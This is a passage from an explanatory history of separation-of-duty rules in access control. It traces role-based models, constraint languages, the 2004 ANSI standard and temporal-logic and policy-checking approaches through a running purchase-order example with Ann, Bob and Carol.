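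They would let Carol run the "create" step on order 8 again. The order does not change, but her name replaces Bob's on the label, so Bob can approve it. They compare this to crossing out a signature so that somebody else can sign and take over the responsibility. Sandhu took up the idea and distinguished three versions. The company can cancel the form and start again, repeat only the latest step under another person's name, or just change the name.

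Changing the name is the quickest option but gives the least protection. Bob approves the supplier and price he chose himself. The label shows two people, but if Carol signed without reading the order, only Bob has looked at it. Sandhu would keep the earlier name in the audit trail, so an auditor could at least discover the change later.

### Where the object-based rule is too strict

Simon and Zurko object that the object-based rule stops people from acting twice on the same object even when the organisation sees nothing wrong with it. For example, Ann's company allows Ann to create order 7, Bob to approve it and Ann to pay. Under the object-based rule, Ann cannot pay because she created the order. Like Sandhu's default, the rule permits 6 of the company's 18 arrangements.

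The difference matters most when somebody is ill. With Carol away, Ann and Bob can still complete an order in four ways under the company's own rule, since either can create it, the other approves it, and either can pay. Under the object-based rule they cannot complete it at all, and re-signing does not help because there is no third person to take over a signature.

Small corrections can cause trouble too. If "correct order" is a separate type of transaction, Ann cannot use it to change 100 boxes of paper to 10 on an order she created, although she is the person most likely to know what she meant. The problem is worse in Ammann and Sandhu's purchase order example, because the object-based rule forbids a required step, in which the project leader comes back and agrees to the order that the clerk prepared from his request.

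## 1992 to 1998: Role-based access control and five kinds of separation

Ann's company would have had to edit a long list of triples by hand or write special software to enforce the rules from the 1980s. In the 1990s, role-based access control gave administrators a simpler way to organise permissions and let them set up some kinds of separation in advance. Researchers also found that "separation of duty" could mean at least five different rules, some of which would allow a request that others would deny.

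### How roles made separation a setting

Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who else may use it. If order 7 is Ann's file, she can let anyone approve it. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, first presented at a conference in 1992, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2009) argued that many companies and civilian agencies should not rely on this method, and proposed role-based control instead. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) extended the proposal. Under role-based control, only administrators assign permissions and users to roles, so users have no discretion over access.

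Suppose the company has three roles. Buyers create orders, approvers approve them and payers pay them. The administrator records once that "buyer" and "approver" conflict. If she later tries to make Ann, a buyer, an approver as well, the system refuses. The same entry covers every employee the company hires and every order they create. With Clark and Wilson's triples, she would have to check each new employee's triples against the rule herself.

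R. W. Baldwin's "named protection domains" of 1990, a forerunner of roles, were named groups of database privileges and users. Simon and Zurko explain that a user could activate only one domain at a time. But an administrator could nest one domain inside another, so a single active domain might include the power both to create orders and to approve them.

An administrator who can switch a rule on can usually switch it off too, so Nyanchama and Osborn (1993), in *Role-Based Security, Object Oriented Databases & Separation of Duty*, wanted separation of duty to apply to changes in permissions as well. They also wanted to stop security officers from altering their own permissions. Jansen (1998), in *A Revised Model for Role-Based Access Control*, corrected errors in NIST's early role model. He expected administrators to keep their administrative roles separate from their ordinary ones, but acknowledged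 that the model had no features to enforce this.

### The history as a table

Simon and Zurko distinguish three kinds of restriction on roles. A system can limit who belongs to a role, who may have it active at a given moment, and what people may do once it is active. To limit what people do, the enforcement program may need the history, the three-dimensional table of principals, actions and objects. After the six requests in the opening example, the layer of the table for order 7 looks like this:

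| Principal | Create | Approve | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ann | Yes | No | No |
| bob | No | Yes | No |
| carol | No | No | Yes |

In the layer for order 8, Bob has a "yes" under "create" and Ann has one under "approve". Of the 18 entries, 13 are "no".

Under the company's own rule, the program checks only Ann's "create" entry for order 7 before she approves it, and stops her if that entry is "yes". Under Nash and Poland's object-based rule, it stops her if her row has a "yes" under any action other than "approve".

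A yes-or-no entry does not record when somebody acted. If the company adds a fourth action, "change price", a table with a "yes" for Ann's change and another for Bob's approval does not show whether Bob approved the old price or the new one. In Nyanchama and Osborn's design, each object carries an ordered list of events, each with the action, the user's identity and the time. If the list shows that Bob approved on Wednesday and Ann changed the price on Thursday, the program can send the order back to Bob.

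### Five rules

Simon and Zurko collected the kinds of separation that earlier writers had described and added history-based separation. A few symbols make the differences easier to see:

- *R*(*u*) is the set of roles that the administrator has assigned to user *u*.
- *A*(*u*) is the set of roles that *u* has active now, in all sessions together.
- *P*(*u*) is the set of actions that *u*'s assigned roles contain between them.
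- *D*(*u*, *o*) is the set of actions that *u* has already performed on object *o*, according to the history.
- *T* is the set of actions in the task, here {create, approve, pay}.

The sign ⊈ means "is not wholly contained in".

Under static separation, no user may have two conflicting roles. For every user *u* and every pair of conflicting roles *i* and *j*,

{*i*, *j*} ⊈ *R*(*u*).

Ann is a buyer, so she may not also be an approver and cannot approve even Bob's orders. The system can check this rule when the administrator assigns roles and need not check it again at each request. Simon and Zurko consider the rule too rigid to be practical, because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles.

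Simple dynamic separation lets a user hold two conflicting roles but not have both active at once:

{*i*, *j*} ⊈ *A*(*u*).

Ann may be a buyer in the morning and an approver in the afternoon. Kuhn, in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997), stated the condition for each session separately. Read literally, his version lets Ann be a buyer in one session and an approver in another at the same time. Jansen's version counts all of a user's sessions together, as *A*(*u*) does. People often shorten the name to "dynamic separation", which can mislead because that term also covers Sandhu's transaction control expressions, which do use history.

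Under object-based separation, no user may act on an object on which that user has already acted. Before *u* acts on *o*, the program checks that

*D*(*u*, *o*) = ∅,

where ∅ is the empty set. This is Simon and Zurko's wording, and it is slightly stricter than Nash and Poland's original, which lets a user repeat the same action.

Operational separation concerns the whole task. No user's roles may together contain every action in it:

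*T* ⊈ *P*(*u*).

Ann may have permission for any two of the three steps. The idea comes from Ferraiolo and colleagues, whose formal definition only prevented a single role from containing every action, so a user with two roles could still have had them all. Simon and Zurko noticed that the explanation, unlike the definition, assumed that no user had more than one of these roles. They fixed the definition by combining the actions from all of a user's roles.

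Under history-based separation, Ann may have every role, and have them all active, as long as she does not perform every action of the task on the same object. For every user and object,

*T* ⊈ *D*(*u*, *o*).

Simon and Zurko wanted a rule that allows more than the object-based and operational ones. It lets Ann act twice on order 7 when the company has no objection, which the object-based rule forbids, and it lets her create one order, approve another and pay a third, which the operational rule forbids. The rule can also cover a collection of objects. If the company treats an order and its invoice as one collection, Ann cannot get round the rule by splitting the steps between them.

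### The same requests under each rule

Ann has created order 7 and Bob has created order 8. Here are four things that Ann might try to do next, each on a separate occasion:

- She approves order 8.
- She logs out, returns with only her approver role active, and approves order 7.
- She pays order 7 after Bob has approved it.
- She pays order 7 after creating and approving it herself.

The table assumes that "buyer" and "approver" are the only conflicting roles, that the system pays only approved orders, and that Ann has every role the rule allows her. Operational separation has two rows because she has to give up either approving or paying. "Does not arise" means the rule has already stopped Ann from approving order 7.

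| Rule | Approve order 8 | Return and approve order 7 | Pay order 7 after Bob's approval | Pay order 7 after her own approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own rule | Allow | Deny | Allow | Does not arise |
| Static | Deny | Deny | Allow | Does not arise |
| Simple dynamic | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Object-based | Allow | Deny | Deny | Does not arise |
| Operational, Ann can create and approve | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny |
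| Operational, Ann can create and pay | Deny | Deny | Allow | Does not arise |
| History-based, task is create, approve and pay | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| History-based, task is create and approve | Allow | Deny | Allow | Does not arise |

Simple dynamic separation does worst. Ann can create, approve and pay a phony order without breaking the rule, as long as she never has conflicting roles active at once. Jansen calls the rule "memoryless" and says this makes it of little use in some settings. It still limits what Ann can do at any one time, which may help if an attacker takes over her session and cannot switch roles.

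More surprisingly, history-based separation lets Ann approve order 7 when the task has all three steps, because she has then performed only two of them. She still needs somebody else to pay, but Carol may well do so without asking questions, since the order has an approval. Of the 27 ways to staff an order, the rule forbids only the 3 in which one person does everything. In 6 of the 24 it allows, the same person creates and approves the order and somebody else pays.

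Simon and Zurko did not run into this problem because their example task has only two steps, creating and approving. If Ann created the order, approving it would complete the task, so the rule stops her. Adding payment as a third step weakens the rule, because approving the order would no longer complete the task. To fix this, the company has to name "create" and "approve" as a conflicting pair and treat them as a separate task. The last row of the table then matches the company's rule in every column.

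Operational separation has the same weakness. Suppose the administrator lets Ann create and approve, Bob approve and pay, and Carol create and pay. Nobody can perform all three steps, and two people can perform each step, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to staff an order. In 2 of them, Ann both creates and approves the order.

Jansen's version of operational separation avoids this by restricting pairs of permissions. If the administrator marks "create" and "approve" as incompatible, no user may have both. This stops Ann from approving her own order, but it also stops her from approving Bob's. Jansen left operational separation out of his list of core features for role-based systems, partly because its definition varied between models.

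### When the order of steps matters

It is not enough for two people to take part if they can do so in the wrong order. Bob might approve a blank form on Monday and let Ann fill in the supplier and price on Tuesday. Simon and Zurko call steps order-dependent when they must follow a certain sequence. They were building Adage, a toolkit for writing access policies, and used it to express a purchase order policy in two rules:

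1. Any authorised creator may create an order.
2. An authorised approver may approve an order if somebody else, who is an authorised creator, has created it.

The approval condition stops Ann from approving her own order. It also stops Bob from approving an order that nobody has created yet or that somebody made up outside the system.

Read literally, however, the condition lets a user who helped create an order approve it, as long as somebody else also created it. In the lunch-break problem, Bob creates order 8 and Carol then runs the "create" step again so that he can approve it. If the history keeps both entries, somebody other than Bob has created the order, so he may approve it. Adage also had a "NeverDid" condition, which requires that the user has never performed a given action on the object. If the administrator added that condition, Bob's original entry would prevent him from approving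 the order even after Carol re-signed it.

Steps are order-independent when people can do them in any sequence. Suppose the company requires two approvals for each order. Either Bob or Carol can approve order 7 first, once Ann has created it. Simon and Zurko add a separate final step so that nobody mistakes an order with one approval for a finished one. In their example the final step is shipping, which the system allows only after two approvers have approved the order, and neither may approve it twice. Anyone on either team may ship the order, including its creator, since three people have already taken part. In Ann's company, this policy would let her create and pay for order 7, but every order would need all three employees.

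Adage enforced a sequence by making each step depend on the one before. The Adage paper acknowledges that this was simpler than systems that could also handle branches and loops, such as returning an order to Ann for correction and then asking Bob to approve it again.

Programs can need the same kind of sequence. In *An approach to Separation of Duties validation for MILS security configurations*, Kort, Kulagin and Rudina describe a computer that downloads a file, verifies that it is genuine and then runs it. The program that downloads the file must not verify it, because it could falsify the result, and the program that verifies the file must not run it, because it could do so before finishing the checks. They note that the designer could use history-based separation or simply assign each step to a different program. With such fixed roles, something else has to ensure that the steps happen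 in the right order.

### Users and their accounts

The rules above apply to users, but a computer system identifies principals. If the system treats Ann's accounts "ann" and "ann-admin" as separate users, she can get round any of the five rules. Even the object-based rule fails, because her two actions are in different rows of the history. To apply that rule correctly, the system must combine the entries for both accounts when it works out *D*(Ann, order 7).

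Adage applies Simon and Zurko's principle of separating duties between users by letting administrators group a person's principals under one "actor" and write policies about actors. But the part of Adage that decides on requests deals only with authenticated principals. Simon and Zurko acknowledge that the system cannot verify that an administrator has linked all of a person's accounts to the right actor. The administrator has to check this some other way, such as by consulting the company's staff records. If the administrator forgets to link "ann-admin" to Ann's actor, Ann can still approve her own order, even if the rule is correct and the history is complete.

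A program can also act under somebody else's account. Simon and Zurko consider a Trojan horse, a program that does something harmful while appearing to do something useful. Ann might write one that approves her order when Bob runs it. The history would then show that Ann created the order and Bob approved it, although Bob knew nothing about the approval.

Adage defended against this by making the user confirm the use of powerful roles through a channel that other programs could not imitate. The administrator could require confirmation every time, only when the role first became active, or never. Asking Bob to confirm each approval would stop Ann's program from approving orders silently, but he might find the requests annoying. Simon and Zurko warn that users look for ways around burdensome security procedures. For the same reason, Adage normally activated roles automatically and kept them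 active until the user logged out. With history-based rules, having several roles active did not let Ann do anything she could not have done by switching between them, but it gave a Trojan horse in her session more permissions to misuse.

### How the rules relate

In *On the formal definition of separation-of-duty policies and their composition* (1998), Gligor, Gavrila and Ferraiolo formally defined a wide variety of separation rules and established how they relate within a model of role-based access control. They wanted to remove the ambiguities of informal definitions and give system designers a choice of ways to implement the rules. According to Ahn and Sandhu, in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, the 1998 paper formalised Simon and Zurko's categories but left out session-based separation and role hierarchies, in which one role includes another.

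Under the definitions given here, static separation guarantees simple dynamic separation, because Ann cannot have two conflicting roles active at once if she never has both. Object-based separation guarantees history-based separation for tasks with two or more steps, because Ann cannot perform every step if she can act only once on each order.

Operational separation also guarantees history-based separation, but only while Ann's permissions stay the same. While they do, she cannot perform every step on an order, because she lacks permission for at least one. Suppose instead that on Monday she may create and approve orders, and does both for order 7. On Tuesday the administrator moves her to a job in which she may create and pay orders, and she pays order 7. She has now performed all three steps on one order, although she never had permission for all three at the same time.

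Promotions cause a similar problem for static separation. Ann creates an order as a buyer. The company then replaces that role with the approver role, so she can approve her own order. Simon and Zurko's definition seems to rule this out, because it says that nobody may "ever" act in both roles. But the formula covers only Ann's current roles, so the system would need a record of her past roles to apply the stronger rule.

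#### Roles that share permissions

Kuhn examined whether declaring that two roles conflict stops one person from completing a task alone. He required that no user have access to all the permissions the task needs, which is the same condition as operational separation. A conflict between roles does not always ensure this. Suppose the company creates a "holiday cover" role that includes permission to approve orders. The administrator has recorded a conflict between "buyer" and "approver", but none between "buyer" and "holiday cover". If Ann has both roles, she can create an order and approve it.

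Kuhn's remedy was to require that no permission in a conflicting role belong to any other role. He proved that static separation with this requirement stops any user from holding all the permissions, provided the administrator has divided them among conflicting roles. With simple dynamic separation, the guarantee covers only a single session. He suggested that organisations too small to divide permissions strictly could use simple dynamic separation and have auditors look for violations afterwards. An auditor might not discover that Ann approved her own order until after the company had paid for it.

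Jansen proposed a less strict remedy. If a buyer may not be an approver, then a buyer also may not have any other role that includes everything an approver can do. This rules out the "holiday cover" role for buyers if it includes all of the approver's permissions. But it does not rule out a case that Kuhn had described, in which two other roles together supply those permissions. Suppose approvers need one permission to open an order for review and another to sign it. If the "reader" role includes only the first and the "signatory" role only the second, neither includes everything an approver can do, so Ann could hold both and approve her own order.

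Kuhn also showed that conflicts between roles restrict how administrators can arrange them in a hierarchy. A "manager" role cannot include both "buyer" and "approver" if those roles conflict, because anyone who activated it would have both active at once. For the same reason, a system with any conflicting roles cannot have a role that includes all the others, like the "root" account on many computers. The buyer and approver roles can still both include a basic "employee" role with permissions that everyone needs.

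### Combining policies

A company usually runs several programs, each with its own access policy, on an operating system or database that has its own policy too. Inknowvation's *Composing Security Policies* (1997), a summary of a research project, describes the result of combining such policies as "generally unknown" and warns that the combination can expose systems to attack. Gligor and colleagues used a simple criterion to study when separation policies can be combined. They concluded that administrators needed new methods and tools to put these policies into practice, even in applications that already supported roles, such as most database systems.

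A gap could easily arise in Ann's company. The purchasing program correctly refuses to let her approve order 7. The order is also a row in a database, and the database administrator has given Ann a role that lets her edit that table to correct typing errors. She opens the database directly and changes the order's status from "created" to "approved". Both systems have followed their own policies, because the purchasing program never received a request to approve the order and the database allows Ann to edit the row.

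Chadwick, Xu and colleagues point out in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC* that static separation assumes the system has full control over all its users' roles. If one administrator makes Ann a buyer in the purchasing program and another makes her an approver in the accounts program, neither program has enough information to detect the conflict.

Policies can also combine to stop legitimate work. Suppose the purchasing department forbids anyone to approve an order they created, and the accounts department forbids anyone to pay an order they created or approved. Carol is ill, so only Ann and Bob are in the office. They could satisfy the purchasing policy alone if Ann created the order, Bob approved it and either of them paid. They could satisfy the accounts policy alone if Ann created and approved the order and Bob paid. But the two policies together require three different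 people, so Ann and Bob cannot complete any order until Carol returns.

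## 1999 to 2004: Constraint languages and the limits of the role-based standard

A basic role-based system records which users have which roles, which permissions each role contains and which roles are active in each session. It does not stop an administrator from making Ann both a buyer and an approver. A constrained model adds conditions on these records, and the system refuses any change that would violate one. Much of the research in this period built on RBAC96, a family of role models that Sandhu and colleagues published in 1996. RBAC96 included constraints but no formal language for writing them.

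### Ahn and Sandhu's constraint languages

The 1990s had produced five named kinds of separation, and more were possible. In 1999 Ahn and Sandhu proposed RSL99, a language in which an organisation could write the separation rules it needed. A year later their *Role-Based Authorization Constraints Specification* extended it into RCL 2000 and argued that trying to list every useful constraint was futile. They expected a policy designer to write the constraints and a security administrator to assign roles within them from day to day.

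In RCL 2000, static separation looks like this:

|roles(OE(*U*)) ∩ OE(*CR*)| ≤ 1.

*U* is the set of users, and *CR* is a collection of sets of conflicting roles. OE is short for "one element" and picks any member of a set. The function "roles" gives the roles that the administrator has assigned to a user, ∩ keeps only those that are also in the conflicting set, and the vertical bars count them. The constraint means that each user can have at most one role from each set of conflicting roles.

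Suppose *CR* contains only the set {buyer, approver}. If Ann is a buyer and a payer, she has one role from the set, which is allowed. Making her an approver would give her both, so the system would refuse.

OE does the work of "for every" in ordinary logic. Ahn and Sandhu proved that any RCL 2000 statement can be translated into a restricted form of first-order logic and back again. Here the translation is

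∀*u* ∈ *U*, ∀*cr* ∈ *CR*: |roles(*u*) ∩ *cr*| ≤ 1,

where ∀ means "for every".

The position of OE matters. These two constraints both limit the roles that a user has active:

- |roles(sessions(OE(*U*))) ∩ OE(*CR*)| ≤ 1
- |roles(OE(sessions(OE(*U*)))) ∩ OE(*CR*)| ≤ 1

The upper expression counts the active roles across all of Ann's sessions. The lower one has an extra OE, which picks out one session at a time, as Kuhn's condition did.

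RCL 2000 can also define conflicts between permissions. If "create order" and "approve order" conflict, no user may get both, even through different roles. This closes the gap that Kuhn found with roles such as "holiday cover". Ahn and Sandhu believed that the literature had overlooked this rule, although Jansen's version of operational separation was very close to it. On its own, the rule still lets an administrator put both permissions into one role, which nobody could then hold. Ahn and Sandhu therefore also suggested that no role may contain two conflicting permissions.

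Users can conflict too, like the brothers John and Jack, who should not approve each other's orders. Ahn and Sandhu's constraint lets at most one of them hold any role from a set of conflicting roles, so if John is a buyer, Jack cannot be an approver. Jack cannot be a buyer either, which seems unnecessary, since two buyers cannot approve anything.

Neither language has a variable for time, so "roles(*u*)" always means the user's current roles. Ahn and Sandhu acknowledged that RCL 2000 could not express constraints based on history without an extension. Without one, Ann's company cannot use RCL 2000 to write the rule that whoever created an order may not approve it.

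### Drawing the constraints

Jaeger and Tidswell objected in *Practical Safety in Flexible Access Control Models* that RSL99 and its successor were too complex. An administrator might write several constraints without being able to tell whether together they expressed the intended policy.

Their concern came from the older problem, known as safety, of determining whether a right can ever leak to somebody who should not have it. Harrison and colleagues had shown in 1976 that no procedure can do this for every configuration of a general access control model. Designers can instead state what must never happen and check each configuration against those constraints, but this only helps if the constraints are right.

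Jaeger and Tidswell proposed drawing the policy as a graph. The nodes are sets, such as the company's buyers or approvers, and the edges are relationships between them. To keep buying and approving separate, the administrator draws an edge from "buyers" to "approvers" and labels it to show that the sets must not overlap.

Jaeger and Tidswell tested the idea on constraints collected from the literature. A single relationship between two sets was enough to express all of them except preconditions, which needed two relationships. But some rules apply to each member of a set in turn, and adding a way to express this made the constraints harder to read. They conceded that the result was not always as simple as they would have liked.

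### Crampton's sets of forbidden events

"Separation of duty is not a complicated concept!" wrote Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*. He thought it was enough to list the combinations of events that must never all happen. Each of his constraints has three parts, which say whom it covers, what they may not combine and when the system should check:

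(*U*, {buyer, approver}, static).

To apply it, the system pairs each user with every item in the middle set. For Ann this gives the forbidden combination

{(Ann, buyer), (Ann, approver)},

and there is one like it for Bob and one for Carol. Ann may have either role, but the system must not let her complete the combination. Replacing "static" with "dynamic" applies the constraint to active roles instead of assigned ones. The company's own rule is

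(*U*, {create order, approve order}, historical).

No user may ever both create and approve the same order. The actions are defined for orders in general, so this one rule covers orders 7 and 8 and all later ones.

Crampton noticed that a historical constraint on roles is less clear. It could mean that anyone who has ever been assigned the buyer role may never be assigned the approver role, or that anyone who has ever activated one may never activate the other. Either rule would deal with the promotion problem, in which Ann creates an order as a buyer and approves it after her promotion, but it would also be harsh, because she could not approve orders that other people created long after she left the buyer job.

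Crampton's simple notation can express only constraints that apply to one user at a time, so it cannot prohibit John from creating an order that Jack approves. His doctoral thesis, *Authorization and antichains* (2002), had used a more general notation that he showed to be no less expressive than existing ones. It represented a policy as an antichain, a collection of sets in which none contains another. If a policy forbids {create, approve}, for example, it does not need to forbid {create, approve, pay} as well.

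#### A blacklist for each user

Crampton also proposed a way to enforce historical constraints without searching a full history. When a user performs one of two conflicting actions, the system adds the other to that user's blacklist. Since a role is just a set of permissions, he called this set of prohibited ones an "anti-role". Here is Ann's blacklist for order 7:

| Request | Answer | Ann's blacklist afterwards |
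|---|---|---|
| Ann creates order 7 | Allow | Approve order 7 |
| Ann approves order 7 | Deny | Approve order 7 |
| Bob approves order 7 | Allow | Empty |

After Bob approves order 7, the system can delete the entry because nobody will need to approve that order again. This keeps the blacklist short, but it assumes that each order gets only one approval. If somebody changes the price and the order goes back for a second approval, the system must restore the entry, or Ann can approve her own order.

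Crampton believed that history tables would be too slow for large systems, but he offered no measurements. A blacklist also records the past, but only the part that affects later decisions. The system has to keep it after Ann logs out, just as it would a full history.

The method works only for pairs of actions, which is enough for the company's actual rule. Suppose instead that the company forbade one person to do all three of create, approve and pay on the same order, and Ann creates order 7. Blacklisting both remaining actions is too strict, because she may still do one of them. Blacklisting only one means guessing which one she will want to do. Crampton suggested storing {approve, pay} as a set and removing each action as she performs it. If she approves the order, only "pay" is left, and the system blocks her from doing it.

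### The 2004 standard

By the late 1990s, vendors were selling databases and operating systems with role-based features but did not agree on what the features meant. NIST started work on a common definition, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved in February 2004. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004) has a required core of users, roles, permissions and sessions. Role hierarchies and both kinds of separation are optional, so a product can conform to the standard without supporting separation of duty.

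Static separation is a collection, called *SSD*, of pairs (*rs*, *n*). In each pair, *rs* is a set of roles and *n* is a number, at least 2. No user may be assigned *n* or more roles from the set. Formally,

∀(*rs*, *n*) ∈ *SSD*, ∀*t* ⊆ *rs*: |*t*| ≥ *n* ⇒ ⋂(*r* ∈ *t*) assigned_users(*r*) = ∅.

Here *t* is any subset of the roles in *rs*, and ⋂ gives the users who have every role in *t*. If *t* contains *n* or more roles, no user may have all of them.

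Earlier models only forbade pairs of roles, which ANSI considered overly restrictive. Setting *n* above 2 allows looser rules. In the standard's example, an organisation lets nobody have three of its four purchasing roles. Ann's company could use ({buyer, approver, payer}, 3), which stops anyone from having all three roles. But Ann could still be both buyer and approver, so the company needs ({buyer, approver}, 2) to keep those roles apart.

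In a system with a role hierarchy, the formula replaces "assigned_users" with "authorized_users", which also counts roles that a user has through other roles. For example, if "manager" includes "approver", a buyer cannot become a manager.

Dynamic separation is a similar collection, *DSD*. Each *n* must again be at least 2, and each *rs* must contain at least *n* roles. The rule is

∀*s* ∈ *SESSIONS*, ∀(*rs*, *n*) ∈ *DSD*, ∀*t*: (*t* ⊆ *rs* and *t* ⊆ session_roles(*s*)) ⇒ |*t*| < *n*.

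In words, no session may have *n* or more roles from the set active.

Both rules depend on what counts as a user. ANSI defines a user as a human being. It acknowledges that the concept could also cover machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents", but leaves them out for simplicity. RCL 2000 had allowed a user to be an autonomous agent. If the company registers Ann's purchasing agent as a user under the RCL 2000 definition, a rule about "any user" treats Ann and the agent as two separate users. The administrator could list them as conflicting users, like the brothers, but would have to know that the agent works for Ann.

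### One user with two sessions

The standard describes dynamic separation as limiting the roles active "within or across a user's sessions", but its formula limits only the roles active within each session. Ahn and Sandhu had already pointed out that a user may have several sessions open at once, for instance in different windows on the same screen.

Suppose Ann has been assigned both roles and the company uses the dynamic constraint ({buyer, approver}, 2). She opens two windows:

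| Session | Active role | Roles active from {buyer, approver} | What Ann does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First window | Buyer | 1 | Creates order 7 |
| Second window | Approver | 1 | Approves order 7 |

Neither session has two of the conflicting roles, so the formula is satisfied, but Ann has approved her own order.

A product could follow the explanation instead and add up the roles in all her sessions. *Dependencies and Separation of Duty Constraints in GTRBAC* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2003) has separate expressions for a role active in any of a user's sessions and a role active in a particular session, so a designer had to choose between them. But adding up the roles gives only simple dynamic separation, which Ann can get round by closing the first window before opening the second. GTRBAC also lets designers restrict a constraint to certain times, but this does not help either, because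 Ann may need to approve Bob's order at the same time as she should be barred from approving her own.

The standard's own example shows where dynamic separation does work. A supervisor in a shop may acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. Someone who has both roles must drop the cashier role before becoming a supervisor, and this forces the drawer to close. There is then no open drawer of her own for her to correct. An order is different because it still exists after Ann stops being a buyer. (Even in the shop, a second session would defeat the formula if the cashier could leave the first one running with the drawer open.)

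### Why roles and sessions are not enough

In 2003, Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr argued in *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* that rewording the session rule could not solve the problem. They claimed that RBAC96 cannot express Nash and Poland's object-based rule, under which a user may perform only one type of action on each object. The ANSI standard uses the same roles and sessions as RBAC96.

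They used Nash and Poland's invoice example, in which a supervisor may enter, verify or authorise any invoice, but may take only one of these actions on each invoice. A constraint on roles can refer only to what a supervisor's active roles permit, not to what the supervisor has done. The closest such constraint would bar anyone from activating roles that together permit two of these actions on the same invoice. But the supervisor role permits all three, so nobody could ever activate it.

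An obvious reply is to split the role into smaller ones. Mossakowski and colleagues proved that this fails as long as there are fewer roles than permissions. The proof is easy to follow with Ann's two orders. She should be able to perform any of the three actions on either order, which takes 3 × 2 = 6 permissions. If the company has only five roles, at least one role must supply two of these permissions. There are two cases:

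- **Both permissions concern the same order.** Suppose one role permits Ann to create order 7 and to approve it. Once she activates the role, she can do both.
- **The permissions concern different orders.** Suppose one role permits her to create order 7 and to approve order 8. The object-based rule lets her create both orders, so she may activate this role for order 7 and another role for order 8. But the role she used for order 7 also permits her to approve order 8, which she has just created.

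The condition on the number of roles is reasonable in practice. For the proof not to apply, the company would need three new roles for every order, or 3,000 roles for 1,000 orders. Even with those roles, the standard's dynamic constraint would be inadequate, because Ann could drop the role for creating order 7 and then activate the role for approving it.

The proof applies to policies written using only roles and sessions. A company can still run a role-based product alongside a separate program that keeps a history. Simon and Zurko's Adage had already combined roles with a history in this way.

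### Adding a history and a clock

Mossakowski and colleagues kept the roles and added an expression for actions that people actually perform. The expression "exec(*u*, *a*, *o*)" means that user *u* performs action *a* on object *o*. With this addition, the object-based rule can be written as a requirement that no user performs two different actions on the same object.

This first version could not express which action came earlier, and it described forbidden outcomes without specifying which requests the system should refuse. Mossakowski and colleagues therefore added temporal logic, which treats time as a series of numbered steps and has symbols for "always", "at some time" and "next", along with matching symbols for the past. They also let a user's authority change from one step to the next. Gligor and colleagues had formalised history in 1998 using sequences of system states, but Mossakowski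 and colleagues found the resulting formulas too complex.

In a logic of this kind, the company's rule becomes

□ ∀*u* ∀*o* (◆ exec(*u*, create, *o*) → ¬ auth(*u*, approve, *o*)).

The symbols mean:

- □: at every step from the start onwards
- ∀*u* ∀*o*: for every user *u* and every order *o*
- ◆: at some earlier step
- exec(*u*, create, *o*): *u* creates *o*
- →: if the part on the left is true, so is the part on the right
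- ¬: not
- auth(*u*, approve, *o*): *u* has authority to approve *o* at this step

Read aloud, it says: "At all times, if a user has created an order, that user has no authority to approve it."

Suppose Ann creates order 7 at step 1. From step 2 onwards, the formula "◆ exec(Ann, create, order 7)" is true, so she cannot approve the order. It stays true even if she opens another window, logs out or moves to a new job, because the formula is written in terms of users, not sessions or roles. She can still approve order 8, which Bob created.

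The formula only restricts authority, so a system that refused every approval would satisfy it but be useless to the company. Mossakowski and colleagues suggest adding an assumption that users have as much authority as their roles and the constraints allow. Ann then keeps her authority to approve order 8, because her role includes it and no constraint removes it.

Temporal logic can also specify the order of the steps. In their invoice example, nobody may verify an invoice before somebody has entered it, or authorise payment before somebody has verified it. Crampton had deliberately left out such conditions because he expected the purchasing program to stop people from approving orders that did not exist. Leaving them out is simpler when every request goes through a program that enforces the right sequence. If Ann can reach the payment step through another program, the access policy must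 require an earlier approval.

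## 2000 to 2012: Checking a policy in advance and enforcing it on a running sequence

Before anybody creates an order, an administrator can look for violations by examining who has which permissions. The enforcement program can also check each incoming request against the history. Between 2000 and 2012, researchers worked out what each method can guarantee and how much computation it needs.

### How many people it takes to hold every permission

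Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, defined the aim of a check in advance without mentioning roles. The administrator lists the *n* permissions that a task needs and chooses a number *k*, which is at least 2 and at most *n*. The policy is that no *k* − 1 users may together have all *n* permissions. Li and colleagues write it as

ssod⟨{*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}, *k*⟩.

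With *k* = 2, this is Kuhn's condition that no single user has every permission. With *k* = 3, two dishonest employees could not complete the task without a third.

One example is a purchase with four permissions: ordering goods, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. One policy requires at least three people for all four permissions, and another requires two people for ordering and payment. The person who orders the goods may still record the invoice. Suppose one employee can check deliveries and authorise payments, and another can record invoices and order goods. Neither can both order goods and authorise payments, so they satisfy the two-person policy. But together they have all four permissions, which violates the three-person policy.

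A role exclusion, such as "nobody may be both a buyer and an approver", is one way to enforce a policy of this kind. The ANSI standard uses the name "static separation of duty" for the exclusions rather than for the policy. Li and colleagues thought this was risky, because administrators might write exclusions without deciding what they were meant to achieve. Exclusions can also stop working when somebody creates or changes a role, as with the "holiday cover" role in Ann's company.

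Li and colleagues also objected to the name "dynamic separation of duty" for exclusions between active roles, because Ann can get round such an exclusion by using two sessions. They argued that these exclusions serve the principle of least privilege instead, under which people should have only the permissions they need for their current task.

### Why the check can be slow

Checking the policy directly is easy when *k* is small. For *k* = 2, a program checks each user's permissions, and for *k* = 3, it checks each pair of users. A company with 1,000 employees has 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. For *k* = 6, however, the program has to check more than 8 trillion groups of five.

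Obvious shortcuts can give the wrong answer. Suppose a task needs six permissions, numbered 1 to 6, and the policy requires three people:

| Employee | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bob | 1, 2, 5 |
| Carol | 3, 4, 6 |

Bob and Carol together have all six permissions, so two people are enough for the task. A program might miss this by starting with Ann, who has the most permissions. She lacks permissions 5 and 6 and needs both Bob and Carol to supply them, so the program would return three as the number of people required.

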